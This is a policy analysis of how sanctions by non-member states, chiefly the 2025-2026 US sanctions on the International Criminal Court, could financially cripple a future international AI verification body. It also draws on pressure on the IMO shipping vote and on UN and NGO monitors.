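# Protecting international AI verification bodies from financial coercion by non-member states

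## How sanctions reach an international verification body

A verification body is an international organisation that checks whether states keep a treaty and reports what it finds. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. States declare their nuclear material and facilities, inspectors visit the sites, and analysts compare the findings with the declarations. The results go to a board of 35 member states. If the board believes a state has broken its obligations, it can refer the case to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or resort to force. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) points out that the agency cannot take such action itself. Its role is to provide information, and to do that it has to pay for salaries, flights,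 laboratories and computers, so it needs a bank willing to move the money.

No comparable body exists for artificial intelligence. Most of the technical work on what one could check begins with hardware because, as Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance*, developers train and run AI models on specialised chips, which are physical objects and therefore easier to control than data or algorithms. An AI verification body would want to know how many such chips a state has, which data centres house them and what computations they run, especially large training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computations today, but that a few years of serious effort might change this. One scheme they describe needs purpose-built verification hardware inside data centres,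 plus a separate data centre that all sides have inspected and trust to run checks without leaking secrets. A body working this way would depend on equipment makers and software suppliers at least as much as on its inspectors.

A member of a verification body has joined its treaty and owes an assessed contribution, which is a compulsory share of the budget under an agreed scale. A non-member state has not joined and owes nothing, but the body may still use its currency, banks and companies. The host state is the country where the body has its seat (Austria, for the IAEA), and a seat agreement binds the two. Financial coercion means using control over money, banks or suppliers to change what a body does or to stop it working.

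The richest recent evidence on financial coercion by a non-member comes from the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences. The United States put the court on its sanctions list on 9 October 2026. The ICC collects dues, pays staff and rents software as an inspectorate does, so sanctions would affect an inspectorate through the same mechanisms, though the politics may differ.

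### Three kinds of pressure

A member can refuse to pay. The body then has less money, but its banks work normally and it can spend whatever it has.

Sanctions by an outsider have almost the opposite effect. They can make it hard for a body to use money it already has, and raising the dues would not fix that. Caracol Radio's *La CPI pide una “solución bancaria soberana” ante rechazo por bancos* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the ICC had received more than 95 per cent of that year's compulsory contributions, many of them early. The court's registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, nevertheless warned the members that an institution can have enough money to operate and still struggle to reach or transfer it.

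A state can also threaten the body's members, banks and suppliers. When the State Department announced the ICC's listing, it left most of the court's routine payments lawful for 180 days to give member states time to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns. Washington could adjust that period depending on their progress (Tulsa Today, *International Criminal Court Sanctions*, 2026). Although the sanctions fall on the court, this condition is aimed at its member governments.

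### Listing, freezing and licensing

A designation is a government's decision to put a person or organisation on its sanctions list. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains the American list. The ICC's entry, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), gives a name, a street address, a founding date and a Dutch VAT number, which is enough for a bank's software to recognise the court in a payment message.

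Adding a name to the sanctions list also takes few steps. Executive Order 14203, the February 2025 basis for the ICC sanctions, leaves the decision to the Secretary of State, in consultation with the Treasury and the Attorney General. They don't have to warn the target first, on the grounds that it could then move its money immediately.

An asset freeze follows, which American law calls blocking. Under OFAC's *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2025), it covers property that is in the United States or in the possession or control of a "US person". Property means nearly anything of value, including deposits, debts, insurance policies, contracts and services. The listed body keeps ownership of its money but cannot draw on it. American holders must keep the money in an interest-bearing account, from which the bank may still deduct its normal charges. US persons may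 not supply the body with funds, goods or services, or accept any from it, so the ban covers software subscriptions as well as bank transfers. The same restrictions apply to any entity in which listed persons own half or more, so a body could not avoid them by buying equipment through its own company.

A general licence is a published permission from the sanctioning government for a class of otherwise banned transactions. OFAC issued four when it listed the ICC. The broadest, according to the National Law Review, covers member states' contributions, salaries, rent, taxes and insurance, and expires on 7 April 2027. The sanctions themselves have applied since October, though UNN's *The ICC called on the European Commission to urgently determine its position* mistakenly gives April 2027 as the date they take effect.

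Licences can also permit less than their titles suggest. When the United States listed four ICC judges in June 2025, OFAC issued a licence giving people about a month to wind down their dealings with the judges, provided that any payment to a judge went into a frozen account in the United States. People who owed a judge money could therefore settle the debt, but the judge could not spend the payment.

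### A payment in dollars

Suppose a member other than the United States owes a listed verification body $4 million in dues. Neither the member's bank nor the body's bank is American.

1. The member's finance ministry tells its bank to pay the body's dollar account at a bank in the host state.
2. Neither bank has direct access to the American payment system, so the dollars must move between accounts that the banks hold in New York. The New York bank that makes the payment for them is a correspondent bank.
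3. Software at the correspondent compares the names in the payment message with the sanctions list and finds the body.
4. The correspondent freezes the money. OFAC's regulations require this of any US financial institution that gains possession or control of a payment in which a listed person has an interest, and an attempt to pay a listed person is enough to create the interest.
5. The correspondent reports the freeze to OFAC. The money stays where it is until OFAC licenses its release or the United States takes the body off the list.

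The member has sent 4 million dollars that the body has not received. Whether the member still owes its dues depends on the body's financial rules. Everyone who chose to make the payment was outside the United States, but the money passed through New York, and the State Department says the prohibition covers transactions "within (or transiting)" the country.

Sometimes a payment is returned to the sender instead of being frozen. OFAC's regulations mention the "blocking or rejection" of a transfer. Once an American bank has control of a payment to a listed body, the rule is to freeze it. A return is more likely if a bank earlier in the chain, such as the member state's own, notices the body's name and declines to forward the payment.

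A general licence changes step 4, but not automatically. OFAC advises payers to cite the licence in the payment so that banks do not stop it. The correspondent must then check that the licence covers the payment, and the National Law Review recommends that American banks document their reasons each time. A bank that finds the checking too troublesome can still decline, because the licence removes a prohibition without obliging the bank to process the payment.

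### Who the ban binds, and who merely runs a risk

In this example, only the New York bank has a direct legal duty to freeze the money. The ban applies to US persons, meaning citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone lawfully in the country, and companies organised under American law. Under the ICC order, those companies' foreign branches and subsidiaries also count as US persons. The ban would personally bind an American inspector working in Vienna or an American in the compliance department of a Dutch bank. Violations carry civil penalties, and wilful ones can be crimes.

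Foreigners face two other dangers, which writing on the ICC often runs together with the ban and with each other.

One route is liability for causing a violation. The executive order prohibits any transaction that causes someone to breach it, so a foreign bank that routes a listed body's payment through New York may itself face a penalty. Baker McKenzie's *OFAC publishes regulations to implement the executive order imposing sanctions* describes this as liability for "causing" violations by US persons, so it applies only when a US person is involved in the transaction.

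The other danger arises even when no American is involved. The Secretary of State may list any foreign person whom he determines to have given a listed person material assistance, or financial, material or technological support, or goods or services. The order sets no minimum amount. A foreign bank that keeps a listed body's account open does not break an American prohibition or face a fine for doing so, but the Secretary can then list the bank too. OFAC's definition of support includes currency, communications equipment, computers and electronic devices, which are much of what a body that monitors data centres would need.

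A secondary sanction is a penalty that a state threatens against foreigners outside its jurisdiction for dealing with someone it has listed. Baker McKenzie uses the term for the risk that those foreigners will be listed themselves. No Peace Without Justice, a campaign group, says in its statement *US Sanctions Against ICC President Tomoko Akane* (2026) that banks face compliance risk "rather than secondary sanctions in law". Much of the disagreement is about how to define the term. Some American programmes, including those on Iran, contain clauses specifically designed to cut foreign banks off from correspondent accounts in the United States, and Executive Order 14203 has no such clause. But a bank listed for material support would lose those accounts anyway, so Baker McKenzie's wider use of the term is the better guide for anyone planning a body's defences.

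The campaigners' wording correctly implies that the threat has so far not been carried out. The listings that No Peace Without Justice recounts up to August 2026 cover court officials, a United Nations rapporteur and three Palestinian human-rights organisations, but no banks or commercial suppliers.

### A payment in euros

A member in the euro area might instead pay its dues in euros, from a bank in Lisbon to the body's account at a bank in Vienna. The transfer then goes through the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA), the common European scheme for euro payments, without involving a correspondent bank in New York.

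If both banks are European-owned and no US person handles the transfer, the American order does not prohibit it. But an Austrian subsidiary of an American bank would count as a US person, and so would an American employee who approved the payment. According to Berliner Zeitung's *IStGH*, the European Commission holds that SEPA transfers run on European infrastructure and should continue under the current American exceptions. The reference to exceptions is odd, since a payment entirely outside American jurisdiction would not need one. The newspaper adds that no ready-made payment route wholly free of American links is known so far.

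Even with every link gone, the bank in Vienna can over-comply, which means turning away lawful business with a listed person to avoid risk. Zavala Giler told the ICC's members on 4 December 2026 that some banks were refusing transactions involving the court because they thought the risks too high, not necessarily because the law forbade them. The American licence for routine payments was still in force that day. UNN, citing Politico, reports that the court had also already rearranged its finances to avoid depending on the dollar or American banks.

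Zavala Giler is a first-hand witness, but he had a reason to press his case because he was asking the members for a state-backed banking solution. In Caracol Radio's account, he named no banks and gave no figure for the payments they had refused. No Peace Without Justice goes further, claiming that banks worldwide "routinely" over-comply with sanctions against listed individuals, but it also gives no numbers. The claim that banks refuse payments seems well supported, but how often they do so is unknown.

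A bank deciding whether to serve a verification body weighs what it earns from the account against the chance of a sanctions listing multiplied by what a listing would cost. If, for illustration, the account brings in 200,000 euros a year and a listing would cost the bank 2 billion, the bank does better to refuse once it puts the yearly chance of a listing above one in ten thousand. The ICC asked for a budget of 195.3 million euros for 2027, which makes it a small client for a large bank, and an inspectorate of similar size would be too. The sanctioning government can raise the bank's estimate of that chance by sounding angry, without listing anybody.

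A refused euro payment usually does less immediate damage than a frozen dollar payment. The money stays with the member or goes back to it, and the body can try another bank, whereas only OFAC can release dollars frozen in New York. But a refusal gives the body no official decision to contest, and no licence would compel the bank to act. The body may also have few other banks to try. UNN reports that the ICC has cut its partner banks to the several that will process payments without ties to the United States, and a refusal by one of those would be much harder to work around.

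## The United States sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The United States has never belonged to the ICC. President Bill Clinton signed the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, on 31 December 2000, but George W. Bush renounced the signature because he feared unfair prosecutions of Americans (Associated Press, *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting*, ABC News, 2026). In 2002, the year the court opened, Congress passed a law to shield American soldiers and officials from it. Later presidents of both parties kept objecting to the court, but only Donald Trump has backed the objection with asset freezes.

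President Donald Trump first imposed sanctions on ICC officials in 2020, under Executive Order 13928. The officials were investigating alleged crimes by American personnel in Afghanistan, according to The Standard's *Trump's war with ICC exposes global battle over presidential immunity*. President Joe Biden ended the programme and lifted the sanctions by executive order on 1 April 2021 (date from the law firm Steptoe's guide for companies, *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026)).

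On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump rescinded Biden's order. The commentary *OFAC ICC EO 2* treats this as an apparent attempt to revive the 2020 programme. Whether the rescission had legally done so soon stopped mattering, because on 6 February he signed Executive Order 14203, with largely similar grounds for listing people. The court had been free of sanctions for less than four years. A verification body that outlasts one hostile government should not expect a longer reprieve, and would do well to use that time to prepare.

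### Grounds for listing and protected persons

Trump (2025), in *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court*, declared a national emergency over any attempt by the court to investigate, arrest, detain or prosecute a "protected person". American law gives a president these sanctions powers only in a declared emergency, and he extended this one for another year in January 2026. The Secretary of State can list a foreign person or organisation on any of three grounds:

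1. They directly engaged in such an attempt, without the consent of the protected person's own country.
2. They gave material support to such an attempt or to anyone already on the list.
3. A listed person owns or controls them, or they acted on a listed person's behalf.

When the United States listed the court itself on 9 October 2026, the material support ground became much broader, although its wording stayed the same. Until then, an insurer or translation agency working for the court risked being listed if it helped with the Afghan or Palestinian cases or served one of the listed officials. After that date, any service to the court was grounds for listing, including work on trials that have nothing to do with the United States or its allies.

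The order also bars people who meet these grounds, and their spouses and children, from entering the United States. The Secretary can extend the entry ban to anyone he determines to be an employee or agent of the court, without putting them on the sanctions list.

Protected persons include all US persons, unless the United States joins the court or formally consents to its jurisdiction over them. They also include citizens and lawful residents of US allies that have not joined the court or consented to its jurisdiction. An ally is a member of NATO or a "major non-NATO ally", a status under US law. The order names Israel as an ally and cites the court's arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. On its natural reading, the definition excludes a German soldier because Germany belongs to the court. It also excludes Vladimir Putin, who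 is subject to a warrant from the court, because Russia, though it never joined the court, is not an ally under the order.

### The dispute over consent

The United States argues that a treaty binds only the states that join it. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the Rome Statute, so on this view the court has no authority over their citizens, wherever they act. Trump adds that both countries are democracies whose forces strictly follow the laws of war, and that the court's actions expose serving soldiers to harassment and arrest. Secretary of State Marco Rubio made a more populist case in his October statement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*. He complained of distant "experts" who seek power over soldiers, border agents and elected leaders and do not care what American citizens think.

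The court bases its reply on where the crime took place. It may try members' nationals for crimes committed anywhere, and it may try anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory, according to the Reuters report *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026). Palestine joined in 2015 and gave the court authority over serious crimes committed on its territory since June 2014, according to the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2026). This authority allowed the court to treat two Israeli leaders as suspects, although Israel never joined.

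National courts already work this way. A tourist who commits a robbery abroad can be tried there without permission from the tourist's government. It is unsettled whether a state can give this power to an international court when the suspect is another country's soldier or leader. The territorial argument looks strong for soldiers, since the state where they committed the crime could have tried them itself. It is weaker for sitting heads of state, who traditionally have immunity from other countries' courts. Several diplomats told Reuters privately that the ICC's power over non-members' leaders could be clarified.

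The Rome Statute also addresses the claim that American and Israeli justice is good enough. Under its principle of complementarity, the court steps in only when national authorities cannot or will not investigate. Ireland's attorney general, Rossa Fanning, reminded the court's members of this on 2 December 2026 when he spoke for the European Union, according to ABC Color's *La UE se declara dispuesta a adoptar “todas las medidas necesarias”* (2026). This principle is unlikely to satisfy Washington, because the court's own judges decide whether a national investigation was genuine.

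An AI verification body could face the same dispute. Its inspectors might examine an American company's data centre in a member state, with the consent of that state but not of the United States.

### From one prosecutor to the whole court

The annex to the 2025 order named only Karim Khan, then the court's prosecutor. The administration imposed six more rounds of sanctions before it listed the court itself.

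| Date | Added to the list | Court officials so far | All names so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2025 | Prosecutor Karim Khan | 1 | 1 |
| 5 June 2025 | Four judges | 5 | 5 |
| 9 July 2025 | Francesca Albanese, UN special rapporteur | 5 | 6 |
| 20 August 2025 | Two judges and both deputy prosecutors | 9 | 10 |
| 4 September 2025 | Al-Haq, Al Mezan and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights | 9 | 13 |
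| 18 December 2025 | Judges Gocha Lordkipanidze and Erdenebalsuren Damdin | 11 | 15 |
| 18 August 2026 | The court's president, Tomoko Akane, and trial lawyer Abdoulaye Seye | 13 | 17 |
| 9 October 2026 | The court itself | 13 | 18 |

Most of the 2025 dates come from the National Law Review. The date for Albanese is the date of the wind-down licence in OFAC's *Authorizing the Wind Down of Transactions Involving Francesca Paola Albanese* (2025). The names for December come from RegAlert's *Publication of International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations Web General License 11* (2026), and those of the three Palestinian organisations come from International Business Times UK's *Marco Rubio Vowed to Dismantle the ICC 'Brick by Brick'*. The August 2026 listings come from Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026).

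Published counts disagree because they cover different dates and include different parties. In its report to the United Nations for the year to July 2026, the court counted 11 listed officials, all elected: eight judges, the former prosecutor and his two deputies. Akane and Seye bring the total to 13, which AP's *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* reports as the court's own figure after the August round. The State Department's figure of 17 adds Albanese and the three organisations, and counting the court itself makes 18. Steptoe wrongly describes the 17 as "individuals", since three are organisations.

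Khan still counts among the 13, although he no longer holds office. The Assembly of States Parties, where the court's members vote on its budget and elections, removed him on 24 July 2026 for serious misconduct and serious breach of duty, so his departure should not be counted as an effect of the sanctions.

According to Steptoe, the listings have concentrated on the people behind the proceedings over Afghanistan and Israeli officials. The administration widened its aim in July 2026, when Rubio announced a campaign to "dismantle" the threat he saw in the court. He promised to sanction organisations that work with the court, keep its staff out of the United States and press its members to leave. Weeks later the administration listed Akane, which meant that half of the court's 18 judges were under sanctions. In October the State Department listed the whole court for direct engagement in the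 disputed cases. Rubio said he had delayed this step in the hope that the court would change course or its members would restrain it.

### What the four licences permit

The four general licences issued with the court's listing are numbered 13 to 16 in OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026). The table follows the summaries by Steptoe and the National Law Review.

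| Licence | Permits | Main limit | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Maintaining or winding down operations and contracts: dues, salaries, health insurance, rent, taxes, routine services, bills from before 9 October | Only what is "ordinarily incident and necessary" to those purposes | 7 April 2027 |
| 14 | Telecommunications, internet services, enterprise software, cybersecurity, data storage and cloud services | No exports that American export controls otherwise restrict | No stated date |
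| 15 | Processing of court pensions | Pensions of listed people go into frozen American accounts | No stated date |
| 16 | Detention, health, safety and welfare of nine named detainees, among them the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte | No other detainees | No stated date |

Each licence allows the use of the court's frozen accounts only for the transactions it covers. None covers dealings with people or organisations that the United States has listed separately. An American bank can therefore handle a court clerk's salary under Licence 13, but not Judge Akane's. The licence's wording also leaves some doubt about whether an American company could sign its first contract with the court, because the company would have to argue that the contract maintained existing operations.

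If Licence 13 lapses and is not replaced, the remaining licences will cover the court's needs inconsistently. An American company could still supply the court's payroll software, but an American bank could no longer process staff salaries, though it could still process the pensions of retired staff. Licence 16 would allow Americans to supply what is needed to hold Duterte in custody, but it does not cover the cost of trying him and would not apply to a tenth detainee.

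The three open-ended licences are less secure than they appear, because OFAC can amend or revoke a general licence at any time. A verification body in the same position could prepare for the expiry of Licence 13, but it would have no date by which to prepare for losing its software.

### April 2027 as a bargaining deadline

Licence 13 postponed most of the damage, so the administration can offer relief by extending the licence while keeping the sanctions. Rubio said that he had designed the action to let member states negotiate and present a solution. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls the licence an ultimatum, while Fanning told the Assembly that it opened a space for diplomacy. Both descriptions are fair, because the sanctions threaten further damage but the licence delays it until a set date.

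The American demand is hard to meet by that date. Hürriyet's *Trump'tan UCM'ye yetki baskısı* reports that the United States is seeking a complete exemption from the court's powers for the citizens and leaders of non-member states. This would require an amendment to the Rome Statute, which two-thirds of the members would have to approve and states would then have to ratify, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*. Infokava cites an estimate by the news site JusticeInfo that a vote could come in December 2027 at the earliest, eight months after Licence 13 expires.

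By April, then, members can offer at most the "meaningful progress" that the State Department has asked for, and the department will judge whether they have made it. It could repeatedly extend the licence by a few months and ask for more progress each time. The April date already matters to American suppliers, because the National Law Review advises them to plan now for ending their contracts.

It isn't clear what would settle the dispute. Rubio presented the October sanctions as protection for Americans, but Trump said at a cabinet meeting in July that Rubio was "trying to defend Bibi [Netanyahu] and various other people", according to The American Conservative's *U.S. Imposes New Sanctions on Top ICC Officials*. Common Dreams' *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From ‘Financial Strangulation’ by Trump* says that officials reportedly demanded an end to the investigation of Israeli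 leaders and an exemption for members of the Trump administration. If this second-hand account is accurate, a promise not to prosecute American soldiers would not be enough.

The order does not protect Putin, but the American argument about consent would. A rule exempting the leaders of all non-members would also end the court's case against him, which several European governments would find very hard to accept. After a summit in November, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia declared that the ICC and similar bodies should not "abuse their jurisdiction", and Trump said on 20 November that Putin was especially unhappy with the court.

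The members have nevertheless begun to discuss concessions. The Associated Press reports that talking points at a recent meeting of their diplomats included limiting the court's jurisdiction and ending prosecutions of sitting heads of state. One diplomat told Reuters about an idea to exempt soldiers on international missions. Three diplomats told the agency that there was no concrete plan to amend the Statute and that members were unlikely to accept blanket immunity for non-members' nationals. The Netherlands, the court's host state, wants to look for a diplomatic solution before April but insists that the court's independence is not negotiable, according to The Hague Insider's *ICC annual meeting in The Hague* (2026).

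The Assembly of States Parties opened in The Hague on 30 November 2026 with these questions unresolved. Diplomats expected it to agree on who might lead talks with Washington, but not on any reforms. Speaking for the EU, Fanning demanded that all sanctions be lifted immediately but announced no specific protective measure, although *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) had urged the European Commission to activate its blocking statute before the licence expires. The session runs until 7 December, and as of 4 December the members had announced no outcome on the sanctions.

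### The campaign to make members leave

American officials are also trying to shrink the court's membership. *The US campaign against the ICC is heating up* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 22 September 2026 Trump called on every member to withdraw. In the past year, seven states have decided to leave: Niger, Burkina Faso, Mali, Venezuela, Chad, Naoero (Nauru) and Tajikistan. A withdrawal takes effect after a year, so the court still had 125 members when the Assembly opened.

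The American campaign explains only some of these departures. The link is clearest for Chad, which cited the United States. American influence is plausible in Venezuela, whose new government is friendly to the United States, but the court was also investigating alleged crimes there. Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali announced their exits before Rubio began his campaign in July. Tajikistan gave notice on 20 November, after failing for a second time to meet its obligation as a member to arrest Putin when he visited. Diplomats cited by Infokava say Russia is also lobbying some states to leave. Human Rights Watch, a fierce critic of the campaign, accepts that not all seven withdrawals can be linked to American pressure.

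The court can absorb losses on this scale. Japan, its largest contributor, has stayed and paid its annual dues early. According to Yeni Şafak's *ICC chief says US sanctions seek to 'obstruct course of justice'*, Akane told the UN General Assembly that withdrawal does not cancel the obligations a state incurred as a member or affect existing proceedings.

Withdrawals would threaten a verification body more than they threaten the ICC. The court judges past events and can keep a case after the state has left, but inspectors need access to data centres, which they would normally lose once a withdrawal took effect. The remaining members might also start to doubt whether they should accept limits that the departing state no longer does. An AI agreement could be ruined by the departure of one state with many AI chips, while the court can lose seven small states with little harm.

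### Effects on the court's work

No public decision by the judges shows them yielding to the sanctions. On 15 December 2025 the court's Appeals Chamber confirmed an earlier ruling on whether the prosecutor had to send certain notifications before investigating in the Palestine case. Three days later the United States listed Lordkipanidze and Damdin. The warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant were still in force when Akane addressed the General Assembly after the October listing. Duterte's trial, the biggest in the court's history according to Infokava, opened as planned on 30 November.

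The court has said that it will concentrate its Afghanistan investigation on the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State, and will "deprioritize" allegations against American forces, the CIA and the former Afghan government. The prosecutor made this apparent concession before Trump signed Executive Order 14203, so the order cannot have caused it. The investigation was still one of the two main reasons for the listings, which suggests that shelving a line of inquiry gives little protection while the legal claim behind it stands.

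The damage is easier to see in the court's administration. In September, eleven days before the United States listed the court itself, the Assembly's leadership moved the annual session from New York to The Hague because listed officials and some delegates could not be sure of entering the United States (ICC, *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties*, 2026). Court staff have also had to rearrange banking, software and health insurance, and the listed judges have lost access to everyday services.

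The sanctions have also harmed people outside the court. Deborah Ruiz Verduzco, who directs the court's Trust Fund for Victims, told the Associated Press that sanctions had forced a partner organisation to abandon a project providing medical care to victims. The project is now more than a year behind. She would not name it, for fear of drawing further sanctions. A delay that long must have begun well before October 2026, when the United States had listed only individuals and outside groups, so those listings were enough to frighten off a partner of the institution.

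Some effects of the sanctions would not be publicly visible, such as warrants a prosecutor decided not to request or evidence that witnesses and campaign groups chose not to share. Fanning warned of an intimidating effect on investigations, victims and witnesses but did not measure it. The public record supports the narrower claim that the judges have continued with the cases the United States most wants stopped.

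Member governments have shifted their positions more than the judges have. Some of their diplomats now discuss limits on the court's jurisdiction that would apply to both the Netanyahu and Putin cases, and only governments can amend the Rome Statute. An AI verification body could face the same problem. Its inspectors might refuse to soften a report, but they could do little if member states agreed to narrow what they may inspect.

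## Financial pressure on other monitors and treaty bodies

American pressure on governments worked faster in a dispute over shipping. In October 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates international shipping, was close to adopting a worldwide charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States, itself a member, threatened states that supported the charge, and a narrow majority voted to postpone it. The United States did not freeze the IMO's money or impose sanctions on its staff.

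### The shipping vote

The charge was part of the Net-Zero Framework, which would set two clean-fuel standards for large ships and tighten them every year (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026, *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*). A ship that missed the stricter standard would pay a fee into a fund run by the IMO, and one that missed both would pay more. The fund would reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries with their costs. The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework* puts the expected income at 10 to 15 billion dollars a year.

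That income was a large part of the American objection. Zaritsky and Patrick argue that Washington objects less to taxing shipping than to a tax that the US Treasury neither collects nor spends. The cost to Americans would have been only about 15 dollars per person a year by 2030. The United States also had a commercial interest, since it is the top exporter of liquefied natural gas and the chair of its Federal Maritime Commission wanted that fuel to count towards compliance. An AI verification body that funded itself with a levy on chips or data centres should expect a similar objection, even if the levy were very small.

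The United States made its first threat over the net-zero framework for international shipping on 9 April 2025. It walked out of the talks and warned that it might take "reciprocal measures" against the plan's supporters, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*. Sixty-three delegations approved the text anyway.

Washington became more specific over the next six months. On 10 October, days before the members met to adopt the rules, Rubio and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, published a list of possible penalties. The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote* (2025) gives the main ones:

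- sanctions on individual officials
- extra port fees for ships that a supporting country owned, operated or flagged
- limits on visas for ships' crews
- commercial penalties connected with US government contracts
- investigations that could end with the United States shutting out ships under certain flags

Most of these depend on access to the American market, and only the first resembles what happened to the ICC. A shipping country can move its bank accounts out of dollars, but its ships still have to call at American ports to carry American trade.

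Diplomats also described private threats. According to The San Juan Daily Star, nine of them said that the Americans spoke most forcefully to smaller and less powerful countries, and that Rubio personally promised retaliation to several small Caribbean and Latin American nations. In E&E News' *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*, a European official described people being summoned to the US embassy in London and threats to relatives' visas. The State Department called the accusations of bullying false. The diplomats are anonymous, and some were repeating what colleagues had told them. But their accounts are consistent, and the published list had already included threats against officials, identified by office rather than by name.

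On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025). It would have failed if five of its supporters had voted against it instead. Only 49 delegations opposed the adjournment, so at least 14 of the 63 that had approved the text in April did not vote against delaying it.

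It is harder to say how many of those 14 or more Washington moved. Some delegates told Argus Media that "outside pressures" explained the result better than doubts about the text, while others took it as a rejection of the plan. Saudi Arabia and Russia are large oil producers with their own reasons to oppose it. Other critics doubted that anyone could ensure the revenue was well spent. Trump told the UN General Assembly in 2026 that his administration had stopped the charge, but he had an incentive to claim credit. The best evidence that the meeting was unusual comes from the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, who told AFP that he had never experienced one like it in his 28 years (SpaceDaily carries the interview). The margin was so narrow that the threats needed to move only a handful of states, and they probably did.

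Threats worked in October after failing in April, and three things had changed in between. The penalties were now concrete, and some would fall on officials personally. The American delegation had returned to the negotiations, where it could vote. The Saudi motion also let a nervous government postpone the rules without voting against them, which must have made it easier to give way. These changes came at about the same time, so we cannot tell from the vote which mattered most.

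The postponement has lasted longer than the year members agreed to. In February 2026, an American transport official indicated that the United States would stay in the IMO and try to win the argument there, although it had left other bodies such as the World Health Organization (The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO* (2026)). On 4 December 2026, members deferred adoption again, although most still supported the core design, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

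They also agreed to continue from a weaker text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the new text replaces the two standards with one, to be split again at an unspecified date, and leaves the new targets undecided. Shipping companies could also invest in projects to cut emissions instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return on them. The members could adopt this version in October 2027. Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026) reports that the rules would probably start in 2029, two years later than planned. The opponents have gained a second delay and reopened terms that 63 delegations had already approved.

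### A United Nations expert on the sanctions list

The United States went straight to sanctions against Francesca Albanese, an Italian who has monitored human rights in the occupied Palestinian territories for the UN Human Rights Council since 2022. Although the United States is a UN member, it listed her on 9 July 2025 under its order against the ICC, a court she does not work for. Rubio said she was listed because she had encouraged the court to investigate American and Israeli officials. A monitor can therefore be sanctioned because of where she sends her findings.

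Rubio also complained that Albanese had sent threatening letters to dozens of entities, including major American companies, and had recommended that the ICC pursue some of them, as quoted in JNS's *US appeals court reinstates sanctions against Francesca Albanese*. One of her reports had named Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Palantir among the firms allegedly helping the Israeli occupation, according to Daily Sabah's *US reimposes sanctions on UN expert Francesca Albanese*. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon run some of the world's largest data centres. An AI inspectorate would routinely write about the same companies, and an unwelcome finding could bring the same accusation of economic warfare.

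Albanese says she can no longer use credit cards or enter the United States, where some of her official business takes place, and has trouble transferring money and booking hotels (The Jerusalem Post). Her husband and her American daughter brought the court case against her sanctions listing because UN rules do not allow her to sue in her own name (Israel National News, *US appeals court reinstates sanctions on anti-Israel UN envoy Francesca Albanese*).

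A judge suspended the US sanctions on Francesca Albanese in May 2026. The Treasury removed her name from the list on 20 May but restored it on 27 May after an appeals court intervened. In June that court allowed the sanctions to stay in force while the case continues (Ben-David (2026), in *Francesca Albanese loses legal bid to maintain suspension of US sanctions*). The State Department's count of listed parties after the August round still included her.

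The listing has not silenced her. She presented a report to the Human Rights Council in Geneva in March 2026, eight months after she was listed, and in May she was still publicly urging the ICC to prosecute Israeli officials. That is encouraging, but she is only one person, and an unusually combative one. Her example is little help in predicting how a career inspector with a family and a mortgage would behave, or whether experts might now turn down such a post.

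Albanese had less support from governments than officials of the International Criminal Court did. When the United States sanctioned judges and deputy prosecutors, the court's member states issued statements defending them. Human Rights Watch (2025) noted that these states were mostly silent about the sanctions on Albanese and three Palestinian organisations.

### The Palestinian organisations

Those three organisations, Al-Haq, Al Mezan and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, are private monitors that document abuses in places UN investigators and ICC staff often cannot enter. The sanctions seem to have hurt them more than any other target considered here. According to Human Rights Watch, Al-Haq and Al Mezan disclosed that banks had closed their accounts, that they had lost funding and that American citizens could no longer work with them. Courthouse News' *Sanctioned for justice*,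 which draws on interviews by a coalition of groups that support the ICC, adds that salaries became hard or impossible to pay. The organisations also lost websites and other digital services, and with them secure access to archives built up over years.

The coalition campaigns for the court, and its evidence comes from the people under sanctions, but closed accounts and departed American staff are what one would expect from the way the ban works. The groups were also poorly equipped to withstand it because they depend on donors, who can stop giving, while the ICC can call on its members and its host state.

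Political support, which had helped before and might have offset some of this, was much less visible this time, according to Courthouse News. When Israel labelled several Palestinian rights groups terrorist organisations in 2021, a number of European governments objected publicly and kept supporting them. One possible reason for the difference is that an American listing might cut a European bank off from dollars, which an Israeli label could not do.

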